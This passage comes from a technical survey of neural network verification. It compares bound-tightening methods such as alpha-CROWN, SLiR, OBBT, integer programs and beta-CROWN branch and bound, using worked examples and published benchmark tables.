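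| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1.2] | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| [−1, 0.8] | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Both functions relax the same ReLU over the same interval, but they need opposite slopes to give tight output bounds. A rule that chooses the slope from the interval alone will therefore leave at least one of the two bounds loose.

### When tighter hidden bounds cannot hurt

The output bound in the example got worse because the relaxation switched to a different lower line. Narrowing the interval does not by itself worsen the bound, either in this example or more generally.

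Suppose a new interval [l′, u′] lies inside the old one, [l, u], and the neuron is still unstable. The new upper line passes through (l′, 0) and (u′, u′). At the ends of the old interval its heights are

- at z = l: u′(l − l′)/(u′ − l′), which is at most 0 because l ≤ l′
- at z = u: u′(u − l′)/(u′ − l′), which is at most u because u′ ≤ u.

The old line has heights 0 and u at these two points. Since both are straight, the new line lies on or below the old one throughout the old interval. The lower line αz doesn't change if the verifier keeps the same slope.

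With the slopes held fixed, tightening an interval can only shrink the region between the lines, and the minimum over a smaller region can't be lower. The best slopes for the new interval do at least as well as the old ones, so the bound with optimised slopes doesn't get worse either. If the new interval makes the neuron stable, the verifier can use the ReLU itself, which lies inside the old triangle.

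The argument compares the upper lines only over the old interval, so it holds only if the value that the relaxation gives z at the worst-case input stays inside that interval. This condition failed in the previous section's example, where a looser interval for z4 improved the bound on f. A linear program over the full triangles doesn't need the condition, because the sides of each triangle already confine z to [l, u], so tighter hidden bounds never loosen its output bound.

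This guarantee applies to the best possible slopes, and a verifier that takes 20 gradient steps may not find them. With little extra computation, the verifier can reduce this risk by starting from the slopes that worked with the looser interval instead of applying the rule again. In the example above, that would keep slope 1 and the exact bound of 2.

### Least area on S-shaped activation functions

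A verifier can choose only the lower line for the ReLU, but it can choose both lines for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Verifiers have used several rules to choose them. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined whether the lines with the least area between them give the best results.

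They start with a small network whose first layer is the same as in the running example: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Sigmoids replace the ReLUs, and the property reduces to

f = 7σ(z2) − σ(z1) > 0.

The true minimum is about 0.334, at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, so the property holds. Zhang and colleagues bound f in two ways. The lines with the least area have a slope of 0.204 and a gap of 0.055 between them, and they prove only f ≥ −0.079. The tangents to the curve at the two ends of the interval have a gap of 0.341, about six times as much area, and they prove f ≥ 0.177. (Both bounds come from rounded coefficients. Without rounding they are about −0.075 and 0.164, so the tangents still prove the property and the least-area lines still don't.)

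The reason is again the location of the worst case, x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, where z2 is −2 and z1 is 0. The least-area line under σ(z2) is 0.055 too low at z2 = −2, which becomes a loss of 0.38 when multiplied by the weight of 7. The tangent at −2 is exact at that point. For σ(z1), the least-area line is only 0.027 too high because z1 is at the midpoint of its interval, while the tangent is 0.17 too high. The best choice is therefore the tangent under σ(z2) and the least-area line over σ(z1), which together give f ≥ 0.307. Zhang and colleagues found this combination by gradient search on the output bound.

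They also compared two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert, on 20 sigmoid networks with 100 images each. The two differ when the curve bends in only one direction over the interval, so that the chord between its endpoints bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. VeriNet takes the tangent at the midpoint, which minimises the area between the bounds, and DeepCert takes the tangent parallel to the chord. VeriNet had the larger average certified radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7. But on 14 of the 20 the averages differ by only 0.0001, and no difference is larger than about 3 per cent. I would not read much into which tool does better on a given network, but the comparison does rule out a large and consistent advantage for minimising the area.

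Zhang and colleagues then compared the hidden intervals layer by layer on two networks with five hidden layers each, one where VeriNet had the larger certified radius and one where DeepCert did. On both, the tool with the larger radius also had narrower intervals for most neurons in most layers, and the difference tended to grow with depth. This suggests that the width of the hidden intervals predicts the certified radius better than the area of each relaxation does. But this is a correlation on two networks, and each tool uses the same kind of lines to compute its hidden bounds and its output bound, so lines that suit a network will improve both.

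### Network-wise tightness

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tightness should be defined for the whole network. They call a linear approximation network-wise tightest if no other linear approximation gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound. A tighter approximation in this sense always gives a result at least as good, but only because the definition compares the output bounds directly. The definition doesn't provide a way to find such an approximation.

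As with the slopes in α-CROWN, the best lines can differ between outputs, and the search for them is non-convex in general. Zhang and colleagues identify two cases in which they can find the optimum.

The first is a network with one hidden layer. Its hidden intervals are exact and don't depend on any relaxation, so they search over the points where the tangents touch the curve, treating this as a convex problem and solving it with gradient steps. Their main results for these networks include only the standard deviation of the certified radius across images, which was 22 to 161 per cent higher than with the other tools. They take a larger standard deviation as a sign of greater sensitivity to the input image, but it doesn't measure how much the verifier proves. The 251 per cent improvement in their abstract also refers to the standard deviation.

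The other case is a network whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, and whose first-layer weights from any one input all have the same sign. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same corner of the input box and its minimum at the opposite corner. Only the upper line's height at u and the lower line's height at l matter, so any rule that makes those two heights exact is optimal. Among such lines, the paper's tool, NeWise, chooses the ones with the least area.

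On 22 sigmoid networks of this type, NeWise's average certified radius was 3 to 61 per cent larger than VeriNet's. But this is an easy case, because interval bound propagation (IBP) is also exact for each output of such a network. When Zhang and colleagues make the negative weights in their small example positive, the lower bound is 1.430, or 12σ(−2), which IBP finds immediately. The restriction also limits the networks' accuracy. Those trained on CIFAR-10 classified only about 40 per cent of images correctly.

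On ordinary networks, with weights of both signs, the results were mixed. NeWise had a larger average radius than VeriNet and DeepCert on all 11 convolutional networks, by under 1 to 36 per cent, and a smaller one on all nine fully connected networks, by 5 to 12 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are closer to monotone because their neurons share weights, but they didn't test this. For the ReLU, the NeWise rule always gives slope 0. This gives the exact minimum of ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 + z), where all the weights are non-negative, but on [−1, 1.2] it proves a lower bound of only 0.8 for ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 − z).

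### Starting from least area and then optimising the output

Kern and colleagues use area to choose the starting lines and the output bound to choose the final ones. Their method, SLiR, is for activation functions that have no convenient formulas for their bounding lines, such as GELU, Swish and Mish, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU.

For any slope m, SLiR computes the offset

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of (σ(z) − mz),

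where σ now stands for any activation function. The line mz + b(m) is the lowest valid upper line with that slope, and taking the minimum instead gives the lower line. For functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and ELU, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For the others, SLiR builds piecewise linear curves just above and below the function once, before the optimisation starts, and computes the offsets from those. Every slope gives a sound line, so the optimiser can change slopes without a new soundness proof at each step.

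SLiR first takes 100 gradient steps to minimise the area of each neuron's relaxation, then 20 steps to tighten the output bounds. Kern and colleagues tested it on networks for handwritten digits with ε = 8/255, using one network per activation function. The table shows how many of 100 images each method proved robust. The second column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

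| Activation | No attack found | α-CROWN, start | α-CROWN, optimised | SLiR, start | SLiR, optimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtanSq | 88 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | failed | failed | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| Swish | 86 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

SLiR proved more with least-area lines than α-CROWN did with optimised slopes, on every function where α-CROWN ran. Much of this gap comes from how α-CROWN handles functions such as Mish, rather than from its choice of slopes. It has no dedicated relaxation for these functions, so it breaks them into simpler operations and relaxes each one, which adds looseness that the optimiser can't remove. The gap is much smaller on GELU, which is a fairer comparison because α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation for it.

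The sigmoid and tanh networks in the same study give the best evidence on how much the starting area matters, since α-CROWN has dedicated relaxations for both. Optimising the output bound raised the number of images proved on the sigmoid network from 27 to 33 for α-CROWN and from 29 to 33 for SLiR with exact offsets. On the tanh network, the number rose from 10 to 20 for α-CROWN and from 16 to 21 for SLiR. SLiR's least-area start proved more images on both networks, but optimisation removed the difference on the sigmoid network and most of it on the tanh network.

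Optimisation is slow, though. On the six digit-classification networks, it raised the number of images SLiR proved from 333 to 360 but took 8.5 times as long. On six CIFAR-10 networks, the number rose only from 103 to 108, for 33 times the running time. Kern and colleagues suggest that the hidden intervals may have been narrower on CIFAR-10, which would leave less room to choose slopes.

### Which lines can be ruled out in advance

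One local tightness requirement is safe to impose. If one valid upper line lies below another across the whole interval, the verifier can discard the higher one, whatever the rest of the network does with the neuron, provided that the relaxed value of z stays inside the interval. Kern and colleagues show which slopes this excludes, using the convex hull of the function's graph over [l, u], which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The useful slopes for the upper line are those between the smallest and largest slope along the hull's upper edge, and the lower edge gives the range for the lower line. For the lower line of an unstable ReLU, this range is always 0 to 1, which is why α-CROWN clips those slopes to that range.

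For other functions the range can be narrow, and it varies between neurons. In one LogLog example it runs from 0.057 to 0.125, so changing the slope by 0.05 would cross about three quarters of it. This makes the optimisation very sensitive to the learning rate. Kern and colleagues optimised unrestricted slopes on a CIFAR-10 network with AtanSq, at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, and the output bounds became much worse after the first step. When they restricted the slopes to the hull's range, the bounds worsened less, but the results still depended heavily on the learning rate.

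SLiR therefore doesn't optimise the slope directly. It optimises a number θ and sets the slope to

a_min + (a_max − a_min)·sigmoid(θ),

where a_min and a_max are the ends of the range. A given change in θ then moves each slope in proportion to the width of its own range, and the bounds improved steadily even at the higher learning rate.

Kern and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn on the digit networks. When they allowed any slope the function takes on the interval, instead of only those in the hull's range, the total after optimisation fell from 360 to 340, although the runs took about 30 per cent less time because there were no hulls to compute. When they kept the hull's range but optimised the slopes directly, the total was 346. The drop was largest for LogLog, where optimisation raised the number of proved images from 23 to 32 with the full method, but only to 25 with the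 wider range and 24 with direct slopes.

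## Optimising each hidden bound directly

In the running example, the exact range of z4 is [−2, 2], but joint optimisation left it at [−3, 2] because raising the lower limit would not have improved the output bound. A verifier can instead optimise each hidden bound as a separate objective. This is called optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT), and general solvers for nonconvex problems also use it to narrow the range of each variable.

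### Two problems for every neuron

For each hidden neuron, OBBT minimises z to get l and maximises z to get u, under constraints that describe the input region and the earlier layers. As with backsubstitution, the verifier processes the layers in order, but the problems within a layer are independent, so they can be solved in parallel. The first hidden layer needs no solver, because interval bound propagation (IBP) is already exact there.

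A network with h hidden layers of n neurons therefore requires solving 2n(h − 1) problems. The largest networks in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues have six hidden layers of 256 neurons, so they require 2,560 problems for each combination of image and ε. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that practical networks can have millions of neurons and so require millions of problems.

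Zhao and colleagues save some of this work by stopping a maximisation once it proves u ≤ 0 and a minimisation once it proves l ≥ 0, because either result shows that the neuron is stable.

### Choosing the solver

The tightness of the result depends on how the solver represents the earlier ReLUs. An integer program represents them exactly. It gives each unstable neuron a variable b that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

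y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and b = 0 forces y = 0. Solving to optimality gives the neuron's exact range, but the problem is NP-hard, so verifiers set a time limit. If the solver runs out of time, the best bound it has proved so far is still valid.

If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program. Eliminating b leaves y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), so this is the triangle relaxation again. In the running example, the linear program bounds z3 = y1 + y2 by 3, and the integer program finds the true maximum of 2.

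This difference can determine whether a property is proved. For example, f = 1.25 − max(0, z3 − 1) has a true minimum of 0.25. Using only linear programs gives the interval [−1, 2] for the hidden value z3 − 1 and a lower bound of −0.75 on f. An integer program gives the interval [−1, 1], and a linear program that uses this interval proves f ≥ 0.25.

Solving many linear programs is slow, and an ordinary solver may not have a valid bound to return until it finishes. Dual methods avoid both problems. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) give each hidden neuron two copies of z, one computed by the layers before it and one that enters its triangle. They multiply the difference between the copies by ρ and add the result to the objective. In the real network the copies are equal and the added term is zero, so every choice of ρ gives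 a valid bound. Separating the copies also makes each layer's problem easy to solve. For an unstable ReLU, the method only has to compare the three corners of the triangle.

For the upper bound on z3, with the same price between 0 and 1 for both first-layer neurons, this works out as

z3 ≤ 2·max(2ρ, 2 − 2ρ) + 2ρ.

Setting the dual variable to 0 gives a bound of 4, which is the IBP bound. Setting it to ¼ gives 3.5, and ½ gives 3, the linear program's optimum. The verifier can stop at any of these values because each is a valid bound. Bunel and colleagues' implementation solves several hundred such problems at once on one GPU, although in their tests they optimised only the output bound this way.

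FROWN applies gradient steps to backsubstitution. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) prove that if each neuron has one upper and one lower line, shared by all targets, CROWN already gives the optimum of the linear program built from those lines. Any improvement therefore has to come from changing the lines, so FROWN chooses separate lines for each target and adjusts them to tighten that target's bound. For z4, it would lower the slopes for both limits to ½ or less and find the exact interval [−2, 2]. It would do the same in the example with f = 2.25 + max(0, z4), where tightening z4 doesn't improve the output bound.

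Lyu and colleagues compared FROWN with linear programs on the same single processor. The table shows how much each method increased CROWN's average certified radius on handwritten-digit networks and how many seconds it took per image.

| Layers × neurons | Activation | FROWN gain | LP gain | FROWN time | LP time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 20 | ReLU | 6.5% | 9.9% | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| 20 × 20 | ReLU | 30.8% | 33.8% | 43.3 | 199.4 |
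| 5 × 100 | ReLU | 5.9% | 6.6% | 10.4 | 446.1 |
| 7 × 100 | ReLU | 7.1% | none in time | 44.9 | over 10,000 |
| 5 × 100 | Sigmoid | 18.8% | 13.1% | 13.1 | 1,319.3 |
| 20 × 20 | Sigmoid | 27.0% | 17.1% | 44.9 | 1,859.7 |

On ReLU networks the linear program did slightly better, as expected, since it uses both lower sides of the triangle. On sigmoid networks it used at most three fixed lines on each side of the curve, while FROWN could search over a continuous range of tangents. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where linear programs were too slow, FROWN increased the radius by 1 to 9 per cent with ReLU activations and by 18 to 38 per cent with sigmoid activations.

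These gains come from optimising the hidden bounds and the output bound together, so they don't show how much the hidden bounds contributed. A year later, α-CROWN used a similar gradient search but made the output bound the only objective.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear programs, dual methods and optimised slopes all gave at best z3 ≤ 3 in the example. This reflects a general limit. Suppose a verifier relaxes each ReLU to its triangle and solves a linear program for every hidden bound, then one for the output. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own z, can give a better output bound. Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier and prove that dual methods cannot get past it, even those that start from the exact ReLU instead of the triangle.

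The same limit applies to joint optimisation. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, α-CROWN overtook a linear program that was below the barrier because its hidden bounds were looser.

Salman and colleagues computed this optimum for real networks to find out how far it is from the true value. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column of results is the barrier, the third is an integer program given an hour per problem, and the last is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which no method found a counterexample.

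| Training | ε | Fixed slopes | LP for every bound | Integer program | No counterexample found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| On a verified loss | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| On a verified loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

On the network trained with adversarial images, solving every linear program gained about 10 points over using fixed slopes, and solving the integer program gained another 27. The networks trained on a verified loss had little room for improvement.

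Not all of the 10 points come from better hidden bounds, because the linear programs also improved the last pass. In another network in the study, improving the last pass alone raised certified accuracy from 32.5 to 39.9 per cent. That network has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its hidden bounds are exact with either method.

Salman and colleagues also computed certified radii for ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest successful change found by the attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius.

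### Passing the barrier with integer programs

The barrier exists because separate triangle relaxations don't capture how neurons vary together. In the example, they allow both ReLUs to output 1.5 where the true outputs are 1. An integer program rules this out. The exact hidden bounds are worth the extra time only if they help enough in the final problem.

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 digit-recognition networks with four architectures and different amounts of regularisation and pruning. For each network they computed "strong" hidden bounds with integer programs and "weak" ones with linear programs, allowing up to an hour per bound. They also computed "naive" bounds with a formula that is looser than IBP and gives every neuron in a layer the same interval, which would be [−4, 4] for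 both z3 and z4.

The weak bounds were mostly close to the strong ones. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, a weak bound was twice as large as the strong one, and the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

Badilla and colleagues then used each set of bounds in a final integer program, giving the solver an hour to find the worst-case input for each of ten images per architecture. The solver reached optimality on the most problems with the strong bounds. But it came within 1 per cent of the optimum on more problems overall with the weak bounds, especially on networks with two hidden layers of 800 neurons. The strong bounds were best on the deepest networks, and even the naive bounds worked well on shallow ones.

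The hour didn't include the time spent computing the hidden bounds, so that time cannot explain why the weak bounds did better. In principle, tighter bounds make the final program easier to solve. However, small changes in the input can send integer solvers down very different search paths, and with ten images per architecture this may account for the result. I take the result as evidence that linear programs often give good enough hidden bounds, not that looser bounds are better.

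Exact bounds help most on deep networks, but they also take longest to compute there, because each problem contains all the earlier layers. The rolling-horizon method of Zhao and colleagues (OBBT-RH) limits each problem to a window of layers. With a window of three, the problems for the fourth hidden layer start from the outputs of the first, which are constrained only by their own intervals. This ignores the dependence between those outputs but keeps the integer program small.

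On one network with four hidden layers, a window of two stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as full OBBT. Zhao and colleagues also limited each problem to 30 seconds, which barely changed the number of stable neurons. Without the limit, bounding the third and fourth layers would have taken more than four hours.

The table shows how the average time per verification problem, in seconds, divided between tightening the hidden bounds and solving the final integer program.

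| Hidden bounds from | Tightening | Final program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 3.5 | 708.6 | 712.1 |
| CROWN | 3.5 | 345.9 | 349.4 |
| α-CROWN | 4.9 | 340.7 | 345.7 |
| OBBT | 121.2 | 81.1 | 202.3 |
| OBBT-RH | 90.2 | 64.7 | 154.9 |

OBBT-RH took 85 seconds longer than α-CROWN to tighten the bounds but saved 276 seconds in the final program. It also settled three problems that had been difficult for complete verifiers, including one that none of the competition's complete verifiers had settled.

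But these are elapsed times, and OBBT-RH used 512 processor threads for the tightening. If all of them were busy, 90 seconds amounts to about 13 hours on a single thread. A machine with 16 threads would need about 48 minutes, more than twice the 20 minutes allowed for the whole problem. α-CROWN ran for five seconds on one GPU.

### Passing the barrier with multi-neuron constraints

A linear program can also pass the barrier if it includes constraints on several neurons at once. Adding y1 + y2 ≤ 2 to the example gives the exact bound on z3 without integer variables. However, there are many combinations of neurons, and finding a valid constraint for each takes computation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids combinations by using a stronger relaxation of a single neuron, which relates the ReLU's output to the separate inputs of its weighted sum as well as to the sum z.

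Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add multi-neuron constraints for just a few neurons. Their method tightens the hidden bounds once, before the verifier Marabou starts its search:

1. Bound every neuron with DeepPoly.
2. Score the unstable neurons, using a rule adapted from those that choose which neuron to split in branch and bound. Take the layer with the highest total score, and select the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
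3. Build constraints that combine these neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. There are 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three.
4. Tighten the constant in each constraint. To do this, split the chosen neurons into their phases, bound each case, and keep the loosest result so that the constraint holds in all of them.
5. Solve linear programs with the new constraints to tighten the neurons' bounds, and repeat from step 1, for up to ten rounds.

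Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness problems for fully connected digit-classification networks, with a time limit of nearly four hours per problem. Marabou settled 301 with the method and 202 with DeepPoly alone. A version with constraints for nearly all unstable neurons settled only 94, because it usually ran out of time.

Most of the improvement came from one network with eight hidden layers of 100 leaky ReLUs (which keep a small slope for negative inputs), where the number of settled problems rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a similar network with five hidden layers, it rose only from 97 to 100, though the average time fell from 129 to 67 seconds. More constraints were worth the time on one network, which had ReLU, multiplication and softmax layers. The version that covers nearly all neurons settled all 36 problems there, compared with 29 for the partial version and 10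 for DeepPoly.

The comparison with DeepPoly doesn't show how much the multi-neuron constraints contributed, because the new method also solves up to ten rounds of linear programs, which could tighten DeepPoly's bounds even without those constraints. α-CROWN would have been a stronger baseline because, unlike DeepPoly, it optimises its slopes.

### When direct tightening repays its cost

The best reason to tighten hidden bounds directly is that the gain grows with depth. In the FROWN experiments, which used 20 ReLUs per layer, the gain was 6.5 per cent with 5 layers and 30.8 per cent with 20. Shmuel and Katz's results on leaky ReLU networks and the strong bounds in Badilla and colleagues' study also suggest this.

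Widening a network mainly increases computation time, because there are more optimisation problems to solve and each is larger. In five-layer networks, going from 20 to 100 ReLUs per layer multiplied the time for linear programming by 37 and for FROWN by 8, while the gain in certified radius fell slightly for both.

Direct tightening also helps more if it stabilises many neurons, because each stabilised neuron removes a binary variable from the final program. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, α-CROWN stabilised 32 more neurons than CROWN on average and saved only 5 seconds in the final program. OBBT-RH stabilised another 168, which partly explains the 276 seconds it saved. If the tighter intervals still contain zero, the final program keeps all its binary variables and benefits only from tighter constraints.

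The extra computation is wasted on easy problems. When Zhao and colleagues allowed little time, quickly computed bounds settled more problems than OBBT, and Marabou solved dozens of easy problems faster without the multi-neuron constraints. It therefore makes sense to try optimised slopes first and use integer programs or multi-neuron constraints only on properties that remain unsettled. Badilla and colleagues suggest a similar progression within a network, with naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs in the deepest.

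These experiments don't show whether direct tightening beats the best current verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN. Zhao and colleagues tested α-CROWN's bounds inside an integer program, without α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with that search to future work.

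## Updating hidden bounds during branch and bound

When the first bound on f is inconclusive, a complete verifier usually turns to branch and bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on f and also searches for an input where f is negative, which would disprove the property. If neither is conclusive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the subproblems with a positive lower bound and splits the others again. The property is proved when no subproblems are left.

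There are two common ways to split. Input splitting halves the range of one input, which works well when the network has few inputs. Activation splitting picks an unstable ReLU and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate subproblems, so the ReLU is linear in each.

Either kind of split leaves fewer inputs in each subproblem, so the true ranges of the hidden neurons can only shrink. The verifier can recompute the hidden bounds for every subproblem to take advantage of this, or it can keep the root bounds, which it computed before the first split. The root bounds remain valid because they hold for all the original inputs, including those in each subproblem.

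### What one split makes possible

The previous section used the output f = 1.25 − max(0, z3 − 1), whose true minimum is 0.25. Triangle relaxations give z3 ≤ 3 and f ≥ −0.75, so the verifier has to branch.

Suppose the verifier splits on z1. In the subproblem with z1 ≤ 0, y1 is 0 and z3 equals y2, which is at most 2. The root interval for z3 − 1 is [−1, 2], so the upper line over the last ReLU is 2·z3/3, and the bound is f ≥ 1.25 − 4/3, or about −0.08. If the verifier first updates the interval to [−1, 1], the upper line becomes z3/2 and the bound rises to 0.25, which verifies the subproblem.

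The other subproblem, with z1 ≥ 0, needs a further split on z2 whether or not the verifier updates the bounds. Counting the original problem, the verifier needs five subproblems if it updates the bounds and at least seven if it keeps the root bounds, because it then also has to split the last ReLU.

The savings can be much larger in a big network. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of subproblems, so stabilising ten of them would divide the worst-case number by 1,024.

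### Why verifiers keep the root bounds

The main reason not to update hidden bounds during branch and bound is computation time. De Palma and colleagues note that, even at the root, these bounds can easily take longer to compute than everything else. Updating them would repeat that work for every subproblem.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing the hidden bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. β-CROWN averaged about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds on the CIFAR-10 Base network, or 0.6 milliseconds each. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but at these speeds one update would have to eliminate more than 17,000 subproblems to save time.

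According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations therefore compute the hidden bounds once, for example with α-CROWN, and then optimise only the last layer. The α,β-CROWN team says its tool optimises intermediate and final bounds jointly, but both accounts may be right, since the tool could do this before the first split. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2021, 2025 and 2026, so a verifier can keep the root bounds and still be competitive.

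If every subproblem inherits the root bounds, it makes sense to spend more time tightening them. Wang and colleagues did this for small, fully connected digit classifiers. Before branching, they used 80 per cent of the time budget to solve integer programs for some of the hidden bounds, and found that this helped. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, they proved 69.9 per cent of images robust, while PRIMA, a verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints, proved 51.0 per cent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better hidden bounds from that of branching.

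### Split constraints in beta-CROWN

Even if the verifier keeps the hidden bounds fixed, it has to include the split constraints in the last pass. Ordinary backsubstitution replaces the split ReLU with a straight line but still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem.

This can make a bound worse. In the running example, the root lower bound on z4 = y1 − y2 is −2, which is exact. After the split z1 ≥ 0, the verifier replaces y1 with z1 and gets

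z4 ≥ z1 − (z2/2 + 1) = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1.

The minimum over the box is −3, at x1 = x2 = −1. But z1 is −2 at that point, so the split excludes it.

β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. (It is unrelated to the slope called β in an earlier example.) For the subproblem z1 ≥ 0, the verifier adds −β·z1 to the expression. This term is never positive for inputs in the subproblem, so the result is still a valid lower bound. For z1 ≤ 0 it adds +β·z1. In the example, the bound becomes

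z4 ≥ −|½ − β| − |3/2 − β| − 1,

which is −3 at β = 0 and −2 at β = ½.

In a deeper network, backsubstitution adds these terms at each layer that contains a split neuron and carries them back to the input. The verifier then adjusts the multipliers and slopes by gradient steps, resetting any negative multiplier to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same result as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

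The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits. If no input satisfies every split, the lower bound can grow without limit as the multipliers increase, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. Branch and bound with CROWN alone can't detect these contradictions, so it needs a linear-programming solver to be complete.

The table shows average times in seconds on the three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. BaDNB is the verifier of De Palma and colleagues. They also introduced FSB, a rule that chooses which neuron to split by quickly bounding the results of a few candidate splits. The older rule, BaBSR, only estimates the improvement.

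| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues, no multipliers | 695.0 | 495.9 | 105.6 |
| BaDNB | 309.3 | 165.5 | 10.5 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226.1 | 118.3 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118.2 | 78.3 | 5.7 |

The verifiers' developers reported the times in the first two rows, so some of the difference may come from hardware. The number of branches depends less on hardware. On the Deep network, where almost no runs timed out, the average fell from 2,455 branches without multipliers to 205 for β-CROWN with BaBSR.

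β-CROWN can also optimise the hidden bounds in each subproblem. This is the joint optimisation described earlier, with multipliers for the split constraints added to the slopes.

Wang and colleagues limit the number of slopes and multipliers by sharing them among the neurons of a layer. But every gradient step still needs a backward pass for each hidden layer, and branch and bound repeats those steps for thousands of subproblems. Zhou and colleagues consider updating hidden bounds during branch and bound too computationally demanding in practice, because the extra computation far outweighs the benefit of tighter relaxations.

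### Using the property to tighten hidden bounds

To prove a property, a verifier only has to rule out inputs with f(x) ≤ 0. It can therefore assume f(x) ≤ 0 when it bounds a hidden neuron, even though f is computed after that neuron. INVPROP (Kotha et al., NeurIPS 2023) uses the output constraint this way.

This is circular because the verifier needs hidden bounds to express the output constraint in terms of the input, but it can work in rounds. Backsubstitution gives a linear function L with f(x) ≥ L(x), so any input that violates the property must have L(x) ≤ 0. The verifier removes inputs where L(x) > 0, recomputes the hidden bounds for the rest, and gets a tighter L for the next round.

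A simple version of this idea proves the property in the example without any branching. At the root,

f ≥ 1.25 − 2(x1 + 2)/3,

which is positive whenever x1 < −0.125. Those inputs are safe, so the verifier can shrink the range of x1 to [−0.125, 1]. Repeating the calculation on each new box gives the following results, with rounded numbers.

| Round | Range of x1 | Upper bound on z3 | Lower bound on f |
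| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | [−1, 1] | 3 | −0.75 |
| 1 | [−0.13, 1] | 2.72 | −0.47 |
| 2 | [0.42, 1] | 2.45 | −0.20 |
| 3 | [0.86, 1] | 2.13 | 0.12 |

In round 3 the bound on f is positive for all remaining inputs, and the earlier rounds showed that f is positive for the others. The example is unusually favourable because L depends on only one input. In a network with thousands of inputs, a single linear constraint usually removes much less of the box.

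The hidden bounds from these rounds hold only for inputs that could still violate the property. In round 2, for example, x1 is at least 0.42, so z3 is at least 0.84. This bound does not hold at x1 = −1, x2 = 0, where z3 is 0. That input is in the original region, but the verifier has already shown it to be safe.

This makes the bounds harder to reuse. An input that satisfies one property may violate another, so the verifier can't use hidden bounds tightened for the first property to check the second. A ten-class classifier may need nine sets of hidden bounds for each image, while one set of ordinary bounds works for all nine properties.

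### How Clip-and-Verify updates hidden bounds cheaply

Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, uses both split constraints and output constraints without recomputing every hidden bound from scratch. Backsubstitution produces a linear lower bound a·x + c for each hidden neuron, and most verifiers use only its minimum over the input box. Clip-and-Verify stores the linear function. When a split adds a constraint, the verifier minimises the stored function again over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint, with no new backward pass.

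The constraint also has to be linear in the input. For a split z ≥ 0 on a neuron deep in the network, the verifier uses the neuron's linear upper bound, which must be at least 0 for every input in that subproblem. For input splitting, it uses L(x) ≤ 0, as in the previous example.

Both cases lead to the same problem: minimise a·x + c over the box subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. With a multiplier β ≥ 0 for the constraint, the lower bound is

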